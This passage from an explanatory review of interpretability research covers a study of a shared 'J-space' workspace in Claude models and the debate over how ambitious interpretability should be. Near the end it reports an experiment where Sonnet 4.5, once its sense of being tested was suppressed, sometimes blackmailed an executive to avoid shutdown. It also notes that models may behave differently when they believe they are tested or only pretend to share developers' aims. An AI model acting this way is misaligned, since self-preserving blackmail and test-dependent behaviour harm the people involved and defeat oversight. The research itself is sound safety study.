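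AI agents can also test descriptions by running their own experiments, as they did for single neurons in Tigges and colleagues' study. Groups of neurons need behavioural tests too, as the misleading ADAG labels show, because a description can predict a group's effect on the next token and still be wrong about its effect on the whole reply.

### A shared format for intermediate results

Explaining a whole model would be easier if its circuits passed results to each other in a common format. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) presents evidence for such a format in Anthropic's Claude models. The idea comes from global workspace theory in neuroscience, which holds that specialised brain processes work mostly in isolation, but that information entering a shared workspace becomes available to many of them at once.

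The researchers looked for this workspace with the J-lens, which gives each vocabulary token a direction at each layer. They define the J-space as the set of activations that are nonnegative combinations of a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. Without this limit, the J-space could include almost any activation, because there are more directions than dimensions.

To replace one concept with another, Gurnee and colleagues put the two concepts' directions into a matrix $V$ and compute

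$$c=V^{+}h,\qquad h'=h+V\big(\sigma(c)-c\big)$$

Here $h$ is the residual stream, $V^{+}$ is a matrix that computes how much of each direction $h$ contains, and $\sigma$ swaps the two amounts. If the stream contains 3 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant", the swap changes these amounts to 0.5 and 3 and leaves the rest of the stream unchanged.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. After the researchers swapped "spider" for "ant", it answered 6. Across 50 two-step questions, such swaps produced the predicted answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

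Swapping the intermediate concepts took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answers, by about 17% of its depth. This suggests that the model uses "spider" to work out the number, and that the swap didn't change the answer directly through a little of "8" contained in the "spider" direction.

Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether the J-space matters more than other representations of the same concept. They estimated a concept's full direction without the J-lens, then split it into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for only about 10 to 15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer as predicted in 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the remainder had the predicted effect in 28%, and this fell to 6% when the researchers stopped the concept from re-entering the J-space.

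### How widely the model uses it

If many circuits read from the J-space, one swap should work for different questions. The researchers replaced "France" with "China" in the J-space on prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and the model gave China's answers. They then tried 16 such operations on countries, months, animals and number words. The swaps worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. Countries worked best and number words worked poorly. Most failures involved concepts that were only weakly present in the J-space before the swap.

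The model doesn't seem to use the J-space for some tasks. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model Spanish passages and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. The model then called the language French and named Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author who wrote in it. But it still continued the passages in fluent Spanish when asked, and it could still detect a French sentence inserted into the Spanish text.

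Removing the ten strongest J-space directions at each position produced a similar split. At its strongest, this ablation reduced accuracy on two-step questions to nearly zero but barely affected sentiment classification and multiple-choice knowledge questions. On maths problems, it did less harm to performance when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered immediately, perhaps because the written steps substituted for the workspace.

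The J-space works this way only in the middle layers, from about 38% to 92% of the network's depth. Its capacity also seems small. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six were present in the J-space at any point, counting all the middle layers together. When the words all came from one category, nearly all of them appeared within the first few items, including words the model hadn't read yet, so it was probably representing the category rather than remembering each word.

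The weights provide separate evidence of sharing. MLP layers amplified J-lens directions up to about ten times as much as random directions. The researchers also identified attention heads that copy these directions between positions. To test these heads, they added a concept to the model's activations and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. Removing the top 1% of these heads lowered the rate at which the model named the concept from 54% to 9%, while removing the same number of random heads did not lower it.

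This is good evidence for a rule for how some circuits combine, in which one circuit can write a concept that many others then use. It doesn't identify all the circuits that write or read a given concept. The J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variance in the model's activations, and the J-lens covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, so most of the model's processing still needs another explanation.

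Independent testing has only begun. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026), neuroscientists who helped develop the original theory, comment on the findings. Anthropic invited their commentary and revised its own report partly in response to their queries, so the exchange improved the study but isn't an independent replication.

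### Full understanding or useful tools

Researchers disagree about whether a whole-model explanation should be the goal. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had moved from ambitious reverse engineering to problems that bear directly on making advanced AI safe. The team measures progress on proxy tasks, which researchers can test today and which stand in for later safety problems. According to Rob Wiblin, who interviewed team leader Neel Nanda for the podcast *80,000 Hours*, Nanda thinks the most ambitious version of the field is "probably dead".

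The team also recommends trying prompting, probes, steering and reading the model's written reasoning before inventing anything more complex. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) cites Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet recognises that someone is testing it, where simple steering worked better than complex methods. A circuit would impress researchers who hold this view if it solved a proxy task that simpler methods couldn't. ADAG's jailbreak result comes close, but the main experiment includes no comparison with a simple steering method.

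Leo Gao, the first author of OpenAI's study of weight-sparse transformers, defended the older goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compares today's methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, which can leave a programmer with several wrong assumptions. Two models might behave identically in every test even though one is only pretending to share its developers' aims, and understanding their mechanisms could tell them apart. Gao also expects future systems to differ greatly from current ones, so he wants to know why a method works, which should make it easier to predict when it will fail.

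He proposes two kinds of evidence. The first is that a model performs no worse when its activations are replaced with values simulated from written explanations. Tigges and colleagues' simulations are a step towards this. The second comes from causal scrubbing, which replaces an activation with one from another input that the explanation treats as equivalent. For example, if a neuron supposedly depends only on whether a string opened with a single or double quote, replacing its activation on one double-quoted string with its activation on another should not make the model worse.

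Gao himself says that every existing method scores "precisely zero" on the strongest tests researchers can devise. He sees this as a reason to value rigour more and work towards a fully interpretable model at the level of GPT-1, though a pragmatist could see it as a reason to work on something else.

One commenter on Gao's post argued that full understanding is impossible because a model contains too much detail for a person to hold. Even a person who looked up only the relevant parts would still have to show that nothing elsewhere in the model invalidates their answer. Self-repair makes this hard to show even in small circuits. Another commenter, a mathematician, asked whether every small region of the data could have its own valid explanation even if no single explanation covers them all. If so, a complete list of circuits might still not provide an explanation of the whole model.

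The Alignment Research Center (ARC) suggested trying much smaller models first. ARC's *AlgZoo*, released in January 2026, contains networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on algorithmic tasks. According to 4o4 AI's summary of the release, also titled *AlgZoo*, the largest network that ARC's researchers believe they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters. They expect that networks with a few hundred parameters will have to become fairly easy to understand before anyone can fully understand one with billions.

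Cammarata is more optimistic about large models, because he expects each explained neuron to narrow the possible explanations of its neighbours. Suppose the labels "V shape" and "cats and cars" fit a neuron equally well. If its strongest inputs detect the left and right sides of a V, the first label becomes much more likely. But mistakes could spread in the same way, because a wrong label would mislead researchers about the neuron's neighbours.

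He looks for evidence in large numbers of experiments on particular neurons and circuits, and treats any single score for a network's readability as only a rough guide, so his view is hard to refute with one measurement. According to a post quoted by thezvi, Gao was among the interpretability researchers who thought the essay was merely "fine".

These researchers might judge the result of one J-space experiment very differently. Gurnee and colleagues placed Sonnet 4.5 in a fictional company where it could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. They then removed directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional". The model said it was being tested in 3% of replies, down from 71%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180.

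A pragmatist would find this result useful because it uncovered behaviour that the ordinary test had missed. The next step would be to see whether a simpler tool works as well, such as the logit lens, which multiplies activations directly by the unembedding matrix. Gurnee and colleagues say it captures much of the same structure. Gao's standard would require an explanation of the computation that led to blackmail, precise enough to replace the real activations without changing the outcome. Cammarata would want to know which neurons wrote "fictional" into the residual stream and which read it.
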